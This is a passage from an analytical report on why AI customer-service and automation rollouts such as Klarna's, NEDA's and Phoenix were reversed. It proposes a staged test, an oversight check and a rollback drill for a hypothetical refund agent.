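The table shows whether each of seven warning signs was present in the main cases. "Before" means a record from before the launch or staff cut documents the sign. "Later" means someone inferred the sign afterwards. "No" means the evidence points the other way or the sign does not apply. The table includes Taobao's AI agent for comparison because nobody has reported a reversal.

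| Sign | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank | NEDA | McDonald's and IBM | Phoenix | Indiana | HMRC | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed or skipped | Unknown | Unknown | Later | Before | Before | Before | Before | No |
| Evidence from another use | Later | Unknown | Before | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |
| Too short an observation period | Before | Before | No | No | Before | Unknown | Unknown | Before |
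| Savings counted from containment | Unknown | Before | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Before | Unknown |
| Staff removed before proof | Before | Before | Before | No | Before | Before | No | No |
| Frontline warnings dismissed | Unknown | Before | Later | Unknown | Before | Unknown | Before | Unknown |
| No early route to a person | No | No | Before | No | Unknown | No | Before | No |

Some entries are judgement calls. Klarna froze hiring rather than dismissing staff. The Commonwealth Bank's employees disputed its figures after it announced the cut but before anyone had to leave. Phoenix counts as having too short an observation period because it had no live pilot. Seventeen of the 56 entries are unknown, so the row totals mean little.

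Early staff cuts appear in five of the seven troubled cases, as do failed or skipped tests. The link between staff cuts and rollbacks is partly true by definition, since a rollback restores human work or cancels a planned cut. Cutting staff makes a failure harder to recover from, because fewer people can take the work back, but it doesn't make the software worse. According to testimony published by openparliament.ca, Canada's payroll department lost "critical capacity and expertise" when it eliminated 700 posts. Early cuts are therefore a reason for caution even when failure is unlikely.

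A short observation period looks like a weak predictor of failure. Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank and Phoenix all had one, but so did Alibaba, which gave its agent to all its Taobao workers after a 17-day trial. There is still good reason to watch for longer, because many repeat contacts arrive late.

Warnings from staff are hard to use because any large project produces complaints. They are more useful when they include something managers can measure, such as the finding that Miramichi's advisors could handle only 150 files each. The Auditor General of Canada attributed the shortfall largely to a lack of training and experience. Before sending more files, the executives could have trained the advisors for a few months and measured again to learn whether the problem was temporary.

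A company that counts savings from containment can measure the staff hours saved and correct the figure, whether or not this warning sign predicts failure. The lack of an early route to a person appears in only two cases. The best reason to provide that route is that customers in the Taobao and debt-collection experiments fared badly after late handovers.

The remaining warning sign, failed or missing tests, is the strongest candidate for predicting failure. It includes relying on evidence from a different task. A failed test isn't always a bad outcome, as the McDonald's trial showed.

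### Do old failures still apply to new agents?

There is a strong case that warning signs from earlier systems don't apply to today's AI agents. Phoenix was ordinary payroll software, and the version of Tessa that researchers tested chose from human-written replies. McDonald's new voice system appears to get more orders right without help than its first, and the best score on a difficult banking test doubled during 2026. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke fewer rules and estimated their chances of success more accurately.

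Abandoned systems also tend to come back. Chappidi and Singh excluded many incidents from their study because the owner had only suspended or changed the system. Several practitioners in their survey expected to return to a dropped project once they had more time or staff. A cancellation may therefore reflect what a team could manage at the time rather than a lasting limit of the technology.

We can sort the old cases by asking what would have happened if the software had made no mistakes. McDonald's would probably have expanded its test. NEDA's users would not have received dieting advice, but NEDA would still have replaced a helpline with software that nobody had tested for that job. The Commonwealth Bank would have been in much the same position, because 2,000 fewer calls a week could not have replaced 45 people. In Canada, accurate software would have prevented many pay errors, but Miramichi's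 backlog was growing before Phoenix was switched on.

Better models can therefore prevent misheard orders, generic answers and many wrong refunds, but they can't correct a forecast that ignores call length, bring back experienced staff, or ensure that an executive reads a consultant's report before a launch. They could make some of these management errors more expensive, because a company that automates 80% of its contacts can cut far more people based on a bad forecast than one that automates 20%.

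Teams that run agents seem to agree that reliability depends on more than the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams, concluded that teams make agents reliable by designing the whole system well rather than by improving algorithms. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), citing the same research, reports that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on human evaluation.

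These figures date from 2025, and teams using current models may need fewer restrictions. The survey also doesn't show whether agents with more freedom failed more often.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would automatically be reliable. This is true of an agent that always succeeds, but a company can't assume it has bought one without testing the agent on its own cases. Old failures are a poor basis for estimating how many mistakes a new agent will make, but they are much better evidence of what organisations forget to check, because those oversights did not depend on the model.

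### A staged assessment for a refund agent

Suppose an online retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Each takes an employee 15 minutes, for a total of 2,500 hours, or the productive time of 20 people. Staff decide 97% of requests correctly, and 8% of customers come back about the same refund within 30 days. The retailer wants an AI agent to check orders, decide requests and pay refunds. The thresholds in this example are also invented, and another company would set its own according to its costs.

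| Stage | Measure | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent works in a copy of the live system | Correct decisions and records on 900 recent requests | Less than 2 points worse than staff, with 95% confidence; no refund to the wrong person | A public test score comes from different work |
| 2. Employees approve every refund for a month | Share of 100 deliberately planted errors that they catch | At least 90% | Approval is no protection if people approve everything |
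| 3. Agent pays refunds of up to $100 for a random quarter of requests | Customers who return within 30 days | Less than 2 points above the other requests, with 95% confidence | Containment would count customers who gave up |
| 4. Retailer switches the agent off for a day | Payments stopped and requests cleared | All 50 test payments stopped; backlog gone in two days | A plan that nobody has tried may not work |
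| 5. Retailer leaves three posts unfilled | Staff hours per 100 requests, including repeat contacts | Saving holds for three months, including a busy one | Spare staff can make a trial look better |

The design borrows from *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026), which sets out a framework for agents that modify themselves. The tester sets the pass mark before seeing any results, freezes the version under test and uses cases that played no part in building it. A high average score can't make up for breaking a mandatory rule. Lonkar has not tried the framework on a real agent, but these precautions are standard in other kinds of testing. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest minimum scores for moving an agent from a pilot to live use. They warn that developers can game such scores, but testing on new cases makes this harder.

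In stage 1, auditors check what the agent and the staff each decided on the same 900 requests. Let a and h be the shares that the agent and the staff got right. If they make their mistakes independently, the agent passes when

(a − h) − 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/900 + h(1 − h)/900) > −0.02

If both score 97%, the left side is −0.013 and the agent passes, but if the agent's score drops to 96%, the left side falls to −0.024 and the agent fails. The failing agent might still be good enough, but 900 cases are too few to show it. An agent exactly as good as the staff would pass about 80% of the time. Lonkar's method makes weaker assumptions about the data and would need at least 15,000 cases to rule out the same 2-point loss, which is more than the retailer receives in a month.

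Even after 900 cases without a refund to the wrong person, the true rate of such refunds could plausibly be as high as about 0.33%. If the agent later handles 6,000 requests a month, that could mean 20 wrong payments. The retailer therefore sets the $100 limit in its payment system, where the agent can't override it, so the worst likely loss from those payments is $2,000 a month.

The retailer also asks its refund staff which requests they expect the agent to get wrong. If they name gifts and orders paid with two cards, the retailer tests the agent on another 50 of each. Asking for specific requests turns a general worry into a prediction the retailer can test.

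Stage 3 must count every customer assigned to the agent, including those it hands to an employee, because otherwise the hardest cases drop out of the agent's results. A quarter of the month's requests is 2,500. With that many, an agent with no effect on repeat contacts would pass more than nine times in ten. Customers can reach a person the first time they ask, and the employee sees the conversation so far. The retailer then waits another 30 days before judging the result, so that the last customers have as long to come back as the first.

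The retailer repeats the first stage with fresh cases whenever it or its supplier changes the model or the instructions. NEDA's chatbot shows why retesting matters, because its supplier added a generative feature after the trial. The retailer always compares the result with the original staff standard. If it compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a loss of up to 2 points each time, five updates could add up to a 10-point loss even though each one passed.

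### A way back that works

Canada's payroll department finished its contingency plan for Phoenix less than two weeks before the launch. The Auditor General found that the department had never tested the plan, and that the plan did not set out the necessary tasks or who was responsible for them. Johnson and colleagues studied cases in which public officials scrambled to find a new way to assess people's care needs after courts ruled their algorithms illegal. The researchers advise organisations to plan and budget in advance for working without the system.

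Restoring the old software is the easy part of rolling back an agent, but as Lonkar notes, it does not undo what the agent has already done outside the company's systems. The retailer therefore holds each refund for an hour before sending the money. In the drill, a manager creates 50 test payments, tells the agent to stop, and checks that staff can cancel all 50 within the hour.

The drill also has to test whether enough people remain. The share of requests an agent finishes can overstate how many posts can be cut, because the agent may finish mostly quick ones. Suppose a team of 20 handles 10,000 requests a month, and in the trial the agent finished 60% of the requests assigned to it, mostly quick ones. If staff time fell from 25 hours per 100 requests to 17, the agent would save 800 hours a month. That is equivalent to about six posts, while cutting 60% of the team would remove 12.

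With 14 people left, the retailer could handle 70% of its requests by hand. If the agent were off for a week, about 700 requests would pile up, which the staff could clear with overtime. If it were off for two months, the backlog would reach 6,000, or nearly four weeks of work for all 14 people, and new hires might only just have finished training. The retailer needs a contractor who can supply the missing 750 hours a month. It should also repeat the drill after each reduction in staff, because a drill with all 20 employees would show very little about how 14 would cope.

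### The cost of waiting too long

The first four stages take about four months, and a cautious manager may want to extend them. If an hour of staff time costs $30, each extra month delays a saving of $24,000, so six extra months would cost $144,000. If the agent gets 1% of its 6,000 monthly requests wrong and staff would have got 3% wrong, each month of delay also gives customers 120 more wrong decisions.

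More testing is worth this cost only if it could change the decision. Suppose good results in the first four stages have lowered a staff cut's chance of failure to 5%, and a failed cut would still cost a year of savings. Another three months of testing would avoid an expected loss of at most 0.6 months of savings (5% of 12 months) and give up almost three months of savings.

Long trials are also a problem when models improve quickly, because the supplier may replace the model before a year of testing ends. The results would then describe an agent that the retailer can no longer buy. Keeping the test cases, graders and procedures ready is better, because the retailer can then check a new model in days.

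The retailer should also decide in advance when to stop. It might allow two attempts at each stage and, if both fail, leave the work with its staff for six months before trying a newer model. A limit like this might have ended McDonald's test with IBM sooner.
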